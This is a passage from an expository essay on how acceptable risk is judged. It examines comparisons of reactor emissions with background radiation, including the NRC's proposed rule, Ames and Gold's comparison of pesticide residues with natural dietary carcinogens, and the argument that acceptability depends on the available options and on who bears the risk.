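To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the argument can say that radiation causes no cancer below some threshold, and that the combined dose from background and the reactor stays below it. The reactor's emissions would then be harmless, which is an excellent reason to accept them. But that reason would be just as good if nature produced no radiation, so the comparison with background adds nothing. Background could even count against the reactor, because people in places with a high natural dose are already closer to the threshold.

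Some people argue for a threshold on evolutionary grounds. *Los Alamos Science* reports their conjecture that living things, having evolved amid background radiation, must have developed effective ways of repairing the damage. Cells do repair it. Cohen cites experiments in which a given dose caused far fewer cancers in mice when researchers spread it over a longer time, presumably because the animals repaired the earlier damage before more arrived. But natural selection has little effect on diseases that appear after people have raised their children. Most solid tumours appear decades after the radiation that causes them, so we shouldn't expect evolution to have made the repair perfect.

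Cohen's own explanation of such experiments leaves some risk at the smallest doses. He assumes that a cancer starts when radiation hits a sensitive part of a cell twice. When two separate particles make the hits, the risk rises with the square of the dose. When a single particle makes both, the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The total is then:

*R* = *aD* + *bD*²

Suppose the linear and squared terms are equal at 500 mSv. At 1,000 mSv the squared term is twice the linear one, so the total is three times the linear term. A scientist who measured the risk at 1,000 mSv and drew a straight line down to zero would overstate the risk of very small doses by a factor of three. Radiation scientists already try to correct for this serious error by lowering the slope at low doses. But the linear term is zero only when the dose is zero, so this model doesn't support a threshold.

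An artificial dose also comes on top of the natural one. If *B* is the background dose and *d* is the dose from a reactor, LNT gives the harm that the reactor adds as:

*k*(*B* + *d*) − *kB* = *kd*

The reactor causes the same number of deaths whether the background dose, *B*, is high, low or zero. People can't refuse the natural dose, and already bearing one risk gives them no reason to bear another. Adler and Weinberg's version of the argument handles this objection better than most because it compares the added dose with the increase people accept when they move house. But people who move to Denver get the benefits of living there, and few of them know that the move increases their dose.

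Radon is a problem for the view that natural doses are acceptable because they are natural. Governments spend public money on finding it in homes and encouraging owners to remove it. They treat it differently from cosmic rays, which are equally natural, because a fan and a pipe can clear radon from a basement, while nobody can shield a town from cosmic rays. Radon also makes up more than half of the average natural dose, so anyone who uses the full 2.38 mSv as a yardstick of acceptability is relying mainly on a hazard that health authorities want people to reduce.

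### What studies of low doses can detect

When researchers study whether small doses cause cancer, chance can easily hide the effect, as Cohen's example of 10,000 men showed. Among 1,000 Americans, about 200 will die of cancer, and *Los Alamos Science* puts the chance variation at 28 deaths either way (two standard deviations). An extra 1 mSv a year for life should add only 3.5 deaths.

The same reasoning gives the size of study needed. If radiation adds a fraction *x* to the share of people who die of cancer, then a group of *N* people has *xN* extra deaths, and these have to exceed two standard deviations, or 2√(0.2*N*). That requires:

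*N* > 0.8 / *x*²

For 1 mSv a year, *x* is 0.0035, and researchers would have to follow about 65,000 people until they died. For 0.25 mSv a year, the number rises to about a million, and for 0.1 mSv to about 6.5 million. These are minimums, because the formula assumes that the researchers know exactly how many people would have died of cancer without the extra dose.

Higher background radiation rarely shows up as higher cancer rates, as Cohen's three western states illustrate. White men there died of cancer at a rate of 140 per 100,000 a year, against a national average of 174, and white women at a rate of 114 against 130. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, even an extra 100 mSv over a lifetime should raise cancer deaths by only about 2.5%. The rate for men was about 20% below average, so other differences between the states must be masking any effect of the radiation. Cohen accepted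 this reasoning but doubted, probably rightly, that people would dismiss the data so quickly if those states had slightly more cancer than average.

Some researchers have taken such figures as evidence for hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation protect people from disease. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions, based partly on this idea, asking it to stop using LNT as the basis for its standards. It turned them down in 2021 after finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported regulating on that basis.

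Places where the natural dose is unusually high offer a better test. If a whole town received ten times the average background, LNT would predict about 75 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 people, and a lifelong study of a few hundred residents could detect them. Researchers have followed residents of Kerala in India, where the coastal sand contains thorium, and of Yangjiang in southern China. Neither group of studies found a clear increase in cancer among people with higher natural doses. This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against LNT, because most people in these areas receive much less than ten times the average, and the small excess LNT predicts for them could easily go unnoticed.

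Leukaemia is the obvious disease to look for, since Cohen describes it as the earliest cancer to develop after exposure and among the most sensitive to radiation. It is also rare in children, so extra cases stand out. British researchers compared natural gamma radiation around the homes of children with and without cancer. A Swiss team used census records to follow children across the country. Both studies found more leukaemia where the natural dose was higher. The researchers had to estimate each child's dose from measurements or maps of the area, which could introduce errors, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary variation in background radiation is harmless.

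Nuclear workers are useful research subjects because they wear badges that record their dose. Researchers can also compare them with one another instead of with the general public, which avoids a bias, since people in work tend to be healthier. INWORKS, a study of workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with accumulated dose, even when the analysis included only the lower doses. The workers mostly received their radiation in small amounts over many years, much as people receive background radiation, so the finding applies more directly to natural doses than data from atomic bomb survivors do.

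The effect of a single millisievert remains unsettled. The ICRP, in a passage quoted by the NRC, says population studies alone generally cannot show whether doses of a few tens of millisieverts raise the risk of cancer. But a defender of the background argument needs a threshold for harm above the natural range, and the evidence increasingly counts against one. According to a 2020 review cited by the NRC, the threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. The average person receives that much from nature in just over four years. A threshold that low could still make background radiation harmless if it applied to each year's dose separately, but not if it applied to the total over a lifetime.

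### The American dispute

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order requires the agency to reconsider both the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limits. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order as saying that these models lead to irrational results, such as requiring plants to "protect against radiation below naturally occurring levels".

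The simplest form of the background argument, that a dose is acceptable if it is below the natural level, doesn't work. Under Wilson's rule of weighing the cost of a measure against the lives it saves, a $100 filter that saves a life is worth fitting even if the dose is far below background, while a billion-dollar filter that saves one life isn't worth fitting even if the dose is above background.

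The NRC announced its response on 1 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the proposal would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 August as the end of the comment period and 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, so the existing regulations still apply. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA, according to Fortune (2026).

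The NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation, which is not what the president seemed to want. It therefore proposes to keep LNT but remove ALARA, and to put less emphasis on LNT's lack of a threshold. That is odd, because a straight line to zero can't have a threshold. The agency makes a better argument about cost. It says that operators have come to reduce doses wherever they can, without a reasonable stopping point, and that the industry's own benchmarks for spending on dose reduction are generally well above the value the NRC recommends.

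Operators would follow a "graded approach" instead of ALARA, taking stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. For the public, one acceptable method would be to weigh the costs and benefits of further reductions only when a projected dose reaches 0.25 mSv a year, whereas Wilson's rule has no such threshold.

Background appears most directly in the NRC's case for allowing larger emissions. At present, a plant's airborne emissions should add no more than 0.1 mSv a year to the dose of the person most exposed to them. The NRC wants to raise that figure to 0.25 mSv. It has to satisfy the EPA that the new figure leaves an "ample margin of safety" under the Clean Air Act, and it offers these lifetime risks of fatal cancer:

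| Source | Deaths per 100 people |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mSv a year for 70 years | about 0.04 |
| 0.25 mSv a year for 70 years | about 0.09 |
| Natural background, at most | about 1 |
| All cancers | about 20 |

The table's arithmetic is right and it gives a fair sense of scale, but it is a much weaker argument for an ample margin of safety. The new figure corresponds to about 875 deaths per million people exposed at that level for life, whereas American agencies have often limited the risk from chemicals to one in a million. The figure looks small here because the NRC compares it with cancer as a whole and with background radiation, which by the same calculation is a major cause of death. Almost any single pollutant would look small in that comparison.

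Few people would actually receive such a dose. When the EPA examined 412 facilities for the present rule, emissions from most of them gave a dose of no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exceeded 0.1 mSv. These low doses make the proposal less alarming, but they also raise the question of who needs a higher limit.

The NRC (2026) stressed in its press release that the public and worker dose limits would stay the same. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency was only eliminating "unnecessary ambiguity". The general limits would stay at 1 mSv for the public and 50 mSv for workers. But companies could apply for a higher public limit at a particular site, and could let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the worker's five-year total stayed within 250 mSv. The NRC did not take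 up a 2025 suggestion from Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, to raise the public limit for everyone. One of the laboratory's reasons was to make the public more accepting of radiation, but if a limit is supposed to reflect what is safe, that is not a reason to raise it.

Critics start from LNT instead of background. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists says that no level of exposure is safe, and that the NRC has confirmed the science behind LNT while discarding ALARA, the principle based on it. If no level is safe, background isn't safe either, and the fact that it is natural doesn't justify adding to it. But the lack of a safe level can't by itself make a dose unacceptable, because then living in Colorado would be unacceptable too. ALARA required operators to reduce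 doses as far as was reasonable, not to eliminate them, so the disagreement is over what counts as reasonable.

In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year, not counting some effects it could not quantify. This suggests that the stakes are smaller than either side implies. The savings are very small for an industry that the president wants to quadruple in size, and they hardly support the NRC's suggestion that ALARA may do more harm to society than the low doses it was meant to reduce.

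## The case for measuring pesticide residues against natural carcinogens

A similar argument to the one from background radiation is made about food. Many plants contain natural chemicals that cause cancer in laboratory animals. Bruce Ames and Lois Gold, two scientists in Berkeley, California, compared the traces of synthetic pesticide left on crops with these chemicals. In the 1970s Ames had devised a quick bacterial test for chemicals that damage DNA. Regulators around the world adopted it, according to *The legacy of Bruce Ames and mitochondrial DNA mutagenicity*, and many pollutants, food additives and pesticides tested positive. Ames's early work therefore gave people reasons to fear synthetic chemicals, but he and Gold later argued that people should worry less about them.

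Comparing chemicals is harder than comparing doses of radiation, because chemicals have no equivalent of the millisievert. Substances that cause cancer in rodents differ in potency by a factor of more than ten million, so a milligram of one may be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

### The pesticides that plants make

Plants produce toxins that protect them from insects, fungi and grazing animals. Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Dietary pesticides (99.99% all natural)*, estimated that the average American eats about 1.5 grams of these natural pesticides a day, compared with 0.09 milligrams of synthetic residues. The natural pesticides outweigh the synthetic residues by about 17,000 to one, which is the source of the 99.99% in the paper's title.

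Cabbage contains 49 natural pesticides and their breakdown products, and people eat between 5,000 and 10,000 such substances. Scientists had tested very few of them. Gold's database of animal cancer tests covered 1,052 chemicals, of which only 52 were natural plant pesticides. Of those 52, 27 caused tumours in rodents. The 27 occur in more than 50 common foods, including apples, carrots, lettuce, potatoes and tea. A cup of coffee contains at least 10 milligrams of chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. At most about 0.05 milligrams of the synthetic pesticide residues a person eats each day could be carcinogenic, so one cup contains as great a weight of carcinogens as 200 days of residues.

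These weights are a poor measure of danger. Coffee supplies about half of the 1.5 grams, and part of that is caffeine, which the same paper lists among the chemicals that did not cause cancer in rodents. More importantly, carcinogens can differ in potency by a factor of ten million, so a 17,000-fold difference in weight means little. The National Research Council's *Carcinogens and Anticarcinogens in the Human Diet* (1996) compared more than 200 carcinogens, 65 of them natural, and found no clear difference in potency between the natural and synthetic ones. Natural carcinogens are therefore unlikely to be weaker as a class, but comparing a particular food with a particular residue still requires the potency of each.

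### The HERP index

Ames, Magaw and Gold, in *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards* (1987), had already proposed a way to allow for potency. They start from the TD50, the daily dose that halves the share of rodents that stay free of tumours over a standard lifetime. The HERP index (human exposure/rodent potency) expresses a person's daily dose as a percentage of it:

HERP = 100% × (human daily dose in mg/kg) / (rodent TD50 in mg/kg a day)

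If a person takes in 0.001 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and the TD50 is 10 mg/kg a day, the HERP is 0.01%. The person's dose is then one ten-thousandth of the dose that gives half the animals tumours.

Ethylene dibromide (EDB) was a fumigant for stored grain. The average American ate 0.42 micrograms of it a day, which is 0.000006 mg/kg for a 70 kg person. Dividing that dose by EDB's TD50 of 1.5 mg/kg gives a HERP of 0.0004%.

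The next table lists some of the 1987 scores beside those of two critics at Columbia University. In *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens*, Perera and Boffetta (1988) recalculated the index from the average amounts Americans consume.

| Source of exposure | HERP, Ames and colleagues | HERP, Perera and Boffetta |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in wine | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Alcohol in beer | 2.8% | 1.6% |
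| Hydrazines in raw mushrooms | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Estragole in basil | 0.1% | below 0.0001% |
| Aflatoxin in peanut butter | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Daminozide, sprayed on apples | not listed | 0.02% |
| Chloroform in tap water | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| EDB in grain | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |

In the 1987 ranking, a daily glass of wine scores more than 10,000 times as high as the fumigant, and a daily peanut butter sandwich scores 75 times as high. The scores for alcohol are about a quarter too high because the calculation treats 30 millilitres of alcohol as 30 grams, when it weighs about 24. Correcting the error lowers wine's score to 3.7%, still far above that of every other food in the table.

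Coffee's HERP ranking depends on which of its chemicals scientists have tested. In 1987 Ames and his colleagues scored a cup by its hydrogen peroxide, a very weak carcinogen, and put it at about the same level as EDB residues. A later table from Gold's group, *Ranking Possible Cancer Hazards from Rodent Carcinogens*, gives 0.1% for the caffeic acid in coffee, about 250 times the hydrogen peroxide score. A food's HERP covers only the carcinogens that scientists have tested and measured in it, so an untested food can look safer than a well-studied one.

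Coffee also shows that the index may be a poor guide to cancer risk in people. In 2016 the World Health Organization's cancer agency reviewed hundreds of studies of coffee drinkers and found inadequate evidence that coffee causes cancer. For some cancers, including liver cancer, the evidence pointed to a lower risk. Alcohol, by contrast, is a proven human carcinogen. Ames and his colleagues acknowledged this limitation, calling the scores "possible hazards" and keeping the word "risk" for estimates based on human data.

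### Low priority or acceptable?

The ranking could support either of two conclusions: that pesticide residues deserve low priority, or that they are acceptable.

In 1987, Ames and colleagues described their index of possible carcinogenic hazards as a way of "setting priorities for concern" and warned against letting hundreds of minor hazards distract society from tobacco and saturated fat. They also wrote that nobody could say whether the natural carcinogens were of major or minor importance. A claim about priorities survives this uncertainty, since the natural chemicals rank above the residues whether the whole list is dangerous or harmless. But the uncertainty would undermine a claim that residues are acceptable, because natural carcinogens, like background radiation, may themselves kill many people.

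The 1990 paper goes further, concluding that at the low doses most people receive, "the comparative hazards of synthetic pesticide residues are insignificant". The word "comparative" limits the claim, but later writers have largely ignored it. A 2024 article, *Exploring health and toxicity in food choices*, repeats the conclusion and then says it is false that organic food is healthier. Ames and Gold had not compared people who eat organic food with people who don't, so their paper cannot establish that.

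Ames and his colleagues' main example of wrong regulatory priorities was the EPA's ban on the fumigant EDB. The EPA estimated that residues in grain could give cancer to 3 people in 1,000, an estimate they blamed on a series of worst-case assumptions. Their HERP index suggests that these assumptions raised the estimate about a thousandfold. If risk fell in proportion to dose, from the rodent dose to the human one, EDB's HERP of 0.0004% would mean 2 or 3 cancers per million people.

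Even that lower figure would not settle whether to ban EDB. It would mean up to ten cancers a year among roughly 240 million Americans, which might be worth preventing if another fumigant did the job safely and cheaply. Ames and his colleagues rightly asked whether the alternatives, food irradiation or more mould on the grain, would pose less risk than the residue. The answer doesn't depend on how EDB compares with peanut butter.

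They also complained that American rules still allowed workers to inhale more EDB than the rodent TD50. The most exposed workers had a HERP of 140%, about 350,000 times that of people who ate the grain. A study of such workers had found no increase in cancer, but it was too small to detect a modest one. The case for protecting these workers first is strong, but comparing HERP scores leaves out how many people are exposed, which the 1987 paper says should be considered when setting priorities. If risk is proportional to dose, about 700 of the most exposed workers would suffer as many cancers as the entire population eating the residue.

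### The recalculated ranking

Environmentalists condemned the ranking as soon as it appeared, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Environmentalists Condemn Report*. Perera and Boffetta criticized it more precisely, pointing out that the 1987 table used average intake for pesticide residues but assumed a full serving every day for natural foods, including dried squid and comfrey tablets, which few Americans eat. With average intake for both, the value for peanut butter falls by a factor of ten and the value for basil by a factor of more than a thousand.

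Perera and Boffetta also objected to the choice of chemicals. The original list included only a few pesticides. When they added daminozide, which growers used to keep apples on the tree, this synthetic residue ranked above mushrooms and peanut butter. Some of the "natural" hazards weren't strictly natural. Nitrosamines form in bacon partly because manufacturers add nitrites, and poor storage increases the aflatoxin in nuts. They concluded that synthetic pollutants and natural carcinogens in the diet generally had comparable scores.

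They were right about the uneven measure. Gold's group itself later used average exposures, and its revised scores of 1.8% for beer and 0.6% for wine are close to theirs. Their claim that the two groups are comparable is weaker. It holds reasonably well for food excluding alcohol, but beer, wine and spirits together score 3.3% in their own table, more than 100 times the figure for daminozide in apples. They also had few natural chemicals to count. The later figure for caffeic acid in coffee is five times the score for daminozide, so a longer list of tested plant chemicals might restore much of the gap that Ames and Gold claimed.

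Perera and Boffetta's best point is that regulation helped make some residues low. Between 1971 and the early 1980s, the average score for PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) in American food fell from 0.01% to 0.0002%, and the score for DDT fell about tenfold. Regulation caused much of the decline. A low score for a regulated chemical is therefore weak evidence that regulation was unnecessary, though it may be good evidence that regulators can now turn to something else.

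### Do rodent tests say anything about food?

An obvious weakness in the argument was that scientists had tested so few natural chemicals. If they had picked the most suspicious ones, the finding that about half cause tumours would be poor evidence about the thousands they hadn't tested. The same doubt applies to synthetic chemicals, but later counts suggest that selective testing isn't the main reason for the high rate. In figures published by the Hoover Institution, 41% of commercial pesticides and 49% of drugs with reported tests were positive. Companies generally test these products because regulators require it, whether or not anyone suspects them. These figures make a high rate among untested plant chemicals plausible, but they don't show how potent any of those chemicals are.

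A test that half of all chemicals fail is also hard to interpret. Ames and Gold suspected that many of the tumours were caused by the size of the doses. Laboratories usually give animals the maximum tolerated dose, which is just short of poisonous. Such a dose can kill cells over a long period, so the surviving cells divide to replace them, and each division can introduce a mutation. If they were right, a trace of the same chemical might have no effect.

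The National Research Council committee reported that tumours had appeared solely at the maximum dose in only 6% of the positive tests run by the government's National Toxicology Program, which counts against this explanation. But the next dose down is commonly half the maximum, still far more than people eat, so a threshold could still exist at lower doses. Perera and Boffetta added that for several chemicals, including benzene and EDB, straight-line estimates from animals had been consistent with the cancers observed in people. They thought it premature to treat any group of carcinogens as harmless at low doses.

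If high doses cause many of the tumours, as Ames and Gold argued, then the TD50 used in their index is an unreliable guide to the effects of small doses of any chemical, natural or synthetic. They accepted this, and marked chemicals that did not seem to damage DNA so that readers could compare chemicals of the same type.

The comparison with natural carcinogens is strongest against people who rely on rodent tests to condemn pesticide residues. If the tests predict what small doses do to humans, cabbage and coffee should worry us too, and if they don't, they are no reason to fear the residues. Someone who cites only a positive rodent test against a pesticide therefore needs to explain why the same evidence doesn't count against lettuce. A critic can answer the argument by showing that a particular pesticide harms people in a way that common plant chemicals do not, or by citing human data.

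### Protective substances, choice and children

Fruit and vegetables contain vitamins, fibre and other substances that may protect against cancer, and these may offset the natural carcinogens in the same food. A pesticide residue brings no such benefit. Ames and his colleagues emphasised the protective effect themselves, citing lower cancer rates among people who eat plenty of fruit and vegetables as a reason not to worry about natural pesticides. This weakens the comparison, because a carcinogen eaten with protective substances is a poor guide to one that comes without them. But conventionally grown vegetables contain the protective substances too, so someone who avoids vegetables for fear of residues gives up the benefit along with the hazard.

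In *Environmental Pollution, Pesticides, and the Prevention of Cancer*, Ames and Gold (1997) argued that if farmers used fewer pesticides and prices rose, people would eat less produce and cancer might increase. They stated that the quarter of the population that eats the fewest fruits and vegetables has about twice the cancer rate, for most types of cancer, of the quarter that eats the most. Later evidence has weakened the argument. A European study of nearly half a million people, which Boffetta led in 2010, found only about 3% less cancer for every extra 200 grams of fruit and vegetables a day. More expensive produce could still do harm, but probably much less than Ames and Gold expected.

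Critics also say that spraying plants, unlike eating them, is optional. The same objection applies to the argument from background radiation. The objection is valid but incomplete, because avoiding a pesticide can create other risks. Plant breeders once produced a potato that resisted insects without spraying, but had to withdraw it because its natural toxins made it poisonous to people. Farmers sprayed lead arsenate, which contains two carcinogens, until modern pesticides replaced it.

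Perera and Boffetta made the related point that people can change what they eat or drink but can't control pollution in their air and water. A shopper who learns that wine scores 4.7% can stop drinking it, but she can't see which apples contain daminozide. The government may therefore have good reason to act on daminozide, even though it is the smaller hazard, and let her decide whether to drink wine.

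Children are a harder problem because the index assumes a 70-kilogram adult who eats the same diet for life. Perera and Boffetta reported that American children aged one to six received 5 to 15 times the adult dose of daminozide, mostly because they ate so many apple products. If these doses are per kilogram of body weight, six years at that rate raise the average dose over a 70-year life by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. This changes the ranking only modestly, but the calculation assumes that a dose at age three does no more harm than the same dose at age fifty. If young children are more sensitive, the average understates their risk.

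The 1996 committee took a position between the two sides. It judged that most individual chemicals in the diet, natural and synthetic, were present at levels too low to pose an appreciable cancer risk, and that excess calories and fat mattered more. In its summary for the National Academies, it wrote that natural chemicals "may prove to be of greater concern" than synthetic ones, but that the data could not settle the question. It also noted that regulation had kept many synthetic carcinogens out of food. Its reassurance about residues rests on the low doses people eat, so it would hold even if food contained no natural carcinogens.

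### From the Delaney clause to "reasonable certainty of no harm"

The Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The clause applied to a pesticide residue when processing concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, so a residue could be legal on a tomato but illegal in tomato paste. The EPA tried to exempt residues that posed a negligible risk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause allowed no such exception.

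Congress replaced this rule in August 1996, a few months after the committee's report. The Food Quality Protection Act exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required the EPA to find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure to them. The standard applies to both raw and processed food. For carcinogens without a known safe dose, the EPA has generally treated a lifetime risk of around one in a million as low enough.

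The new law moved towards Ames and Gold's position by letting regulators consider the dose, but it also met several of their critics' objections. The EPA must add up exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use in the home, and must assess pesticides that harm the body in the same way together. It must also apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin would protect them. The standard does not let a company defend a residue by showing that it is less hazardous than the natural carcinogens in a food such as mushrooms.

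The Delaney clause still governs food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused tumours in male rats. The agency said the hormonal mechanism that caused the tumours does not occur in humans.

### The margin of exposure

Regulators now often judge carcinogens in food by the margin of exposure (MOE), which resembles HERP turned upside down:

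MOE = (dose with a small, measurable effect in animals) / (human dose)

For substances that damage DNA, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) usually starts from a cautious estimate of the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of animals. If that dose is at least 10,000 times people's intake, EFSA considers the exposure to be of low concern. The 10,000 is made up of a factor of 100 for differences between animals and people and among people, and another factor of 100 for uncertainty about how cancers develop and what happens below the starting dose.

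In 2023 EFSA applied the method to ten nitrosamines, which occur in cured meat, fish, beer and other foods. It started from a dose of 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The most exposed groups of heavy consumers took in about 0.2 micrograms per kilogram a day, a margin of about 50. Across the age groups and countries EFSA examined, margins for heavy consumers ranged up to about 3,300. EFSA concluded that nitrosamines in food were a health concern.

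The old HERP scores can be roughly converted into margins. Under a simple dose-response model, the dose that gives tumours to 10% of animals is between a sixth and a seventh of the TD50, so a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a HERP of about 0.0015%. EDB in grain, at 0.0004%, would pass with a margin of nearly 40,000. The two nitrosamines in a daily serving of bacon, which total 0.009% in the 1987 table, would fail with a margin of about 1,700. Daminozide in apples would also fail, with a margin of about 800, if regulators held it to the same standard. EFSA's more cautious starting point would lower all three margins somewhat.

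The method therefore supports Ames and Gold's view that bacon deserves more attention than EDB in bread, but it doesn't show that pesticides as a class are acceptable. It uses animal data and a fixed margin to assess each substance, so a residue can't pass merely because something natural in the same meal is worse.

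## The view that acceptability depends on the options, not the size of the risk

Size alone has not settled any of the cases so far. Whether to ban EDB depended on how else people could protect stored grain, and whether to fit another filter to a reactor depended on the filter's cost. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984, first published 1981) argue more generally in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and dangers, and accept a risk only because it comes with the best option they have.

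*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), an earlier report for the NRC by the same five authors, uses "bootstrapping" for any method that takes existing risks as the standard for new ones. Comparing a new risk with a table of everyday hazards is bootstrapping, and so is basing a radiation limit on natural background. Such methods assume that the existing risks reflect a sensible balance, and nobody can check that assumption without asking what else people could have done.

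### One risk, two verdicts

Suppose an infection kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who catch it. A drug cures the infection but kills 1 patient in 100,000. An infected patient should take the drug, because it cuts the chance of death from 1,000 micromorts to 10.

Suppose a company then brings out a second drug that works equally well, kills 1 patient in a million and costs $5 more. The patient should now refuse the first drug, although its risk has not changed.

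Using Wilson's figure of $4 million per death prevented, we can compare the options in dollars by adding the price of each to $4 million times its chance of death.

| Option | Chance of death | Extra price | Price plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| First drug | 1 in 100,000 | $0 | $40 |
| Second drug | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | $9 |

The second drug is the better choice as long as its extra price is below $36, which is $4 million times the difference between the two risks. If it cost $50 more than the first drug, its total would be $54, and the patient would do better with the first. So whether the first drug's risk is acceptable depends on the price of the second drug.

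A salesman for the first drug could point out that its 10 micromorts are less than a tenth of the average yearly risk of dying on the road. This was true both before and after the second drug appeared, so anyone who judged the drug acceptable on that basis would reach the same conclusion in both situations and be wrong in one of them, even with better statistics on driving.

### Benefits

A healthy person has no reason to take either drug, since even one micromort is too many if it brings no benefit. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted. American states began to ban the machines in the 1950s, while doctors went on X-raying broken feet. The patients needed the X-ray for a diagnosis, but shoppers could check the fit by pressing a thumb on the toe of the shoe.

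In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to measure how much extra risk people accept for extra benefit. He assumed that accident records show how society has balanced the two. He suggested that the risk people accept rises roughly with the third power of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. Part of his evidence came from American miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages.

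Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his rule depended on how he had handled the data. Because most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger, they subtracted $2 an hour as the going rate for the work alone. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to the rest of the wage. Larger coal mines also paid more than smaller ones but had fewer accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the extra pay compensated for danger.

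Starr's estimates of benefit were just as fragile. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by asking how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the industry's recorded output instead gave about $100. Under a third-power rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold. Otway and Cohen still thought people accept more risk when they expect to gain more, but doubted that any simple formula described the relationship.

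### Alternatives

In the early 1990s, California sprayed the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, which threatened its $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry. The public debate was mostly about how much malathion residents would absorb and how much harm it would do. But some critics, according to the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, believed that spraying could not eradicate the fly because it was already breeding in the state. Even a perfect estimate of the spray's risk would not have answered their objection, because if they were right, the choice was between ways of controlling a permanent pest, including biological control, which would expose nobody to malathion.

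The same chapter criticises comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s for leaving out the option of slower growth in electricity demand. For the same reason, Cohen's comparison of the two fuels doesn't show that the country needs another power station, though it gives a good reason to prefer reactors to coal plants if one is needed.

Researchers can account for alternatives when they measure acceptability. *A risk-risk tradeoff approach for incorporating the public’s risk perceptions* (2025) looks at cleaning in health care, where using more disinfectant reduces infections among staff but increases asthma. The study used a survey of how much of one risk people would accept to reduce the other, rather than a fixed target for infections. This makes sense because a hospital that changes how much disinfectant it uses changes both risks.

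### Voluntariness and the factor of 1,000

Starr's best-known claim is that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If this were true, a defender of the acceptability argument could adjust for choice by dividing the voluntary risk by 1,000. Emissions 1,000 times less dangerous than skiing would then be as acceptable as skiing.

The evidence can't support such a correction. Starr plotted risk against benefit and drew separate lines for voluntary and involuntary activities, about a thousandfold apart. According to Otway and Cohen, the involuntary line rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr gave natural hazards no value for benefit, so their position along that axis was arbitrary. Motor vehicles are also an odd fit for the involuntary line, since driving is the usual example of a risk people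 choose.

When Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards and fitted new curves, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit and voluntary risk with the 1.8 power. Each doubling of the benefit therefore shrinks the gap between them about eighteenfold until the curves cross. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that a curve through three points means very little, so their result is no more a law of human behaviour than Starr's. But it shows that Starr's factor of 1,000 came from the way he drew the lines. Shrader-Frechette (2024) still cites the figure, in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, as what the public apparently demands.

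Starr claimed less than many people who quoted him. The biologist Joshua Lederberg had criticised his article in a newspaper column, and in January 1970 Starr wrote to him from UCLA to complain. Starr said he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He wanted to describe the balance society had struck so far. That is a reasonable aim, but a regulator can't work out which new risks to allow from a description of past choices.

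Whether people chose a risk still matters, even if nobody can quantify how much. Some opponents of adding fluoride to public water supplies would object even if they trusted the safety figures, because residents can't easily opt out. But few risks are simply voluntary or involuntary. Shrader-Frechette points to a survey that treated skiing as voluntary and using a lawnmower as involuntary, although both the skier and the gardener choose to buy and use their equipment. A gardener who chooses to mow the lawn may still not have consented to the risk from a hidden defect in the blade. What people have consented to depends on what they knew and what they could have done instead.

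### Who bears the risk and who gains

A company proposed a plant to decontaminate soil in Chester, Pennsylvania, an industrial city of about 40,000 people, many of them poor and Black. The city already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites. The state offered to estimate the extra risk from the new plant, but residents replied that it was unfair to add any hazard to a city that already had more than its share. Their objection led the EPA to agree to study the city's pollution as a whole. The National Academies cite Chester as a case where the original question, about the new plant alone, was too narrow.

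Even if the state's estimate had shown that the new plant was safer than driving or the refineries, it would not have resolved the residents' objections. The contaminated soil has to go somewhere, so they could not simply demand that the risk disappear. But they could reasonably ask why the risk should always come to them, and whether the places that produced the soil would pay anything for sending it to Chester.

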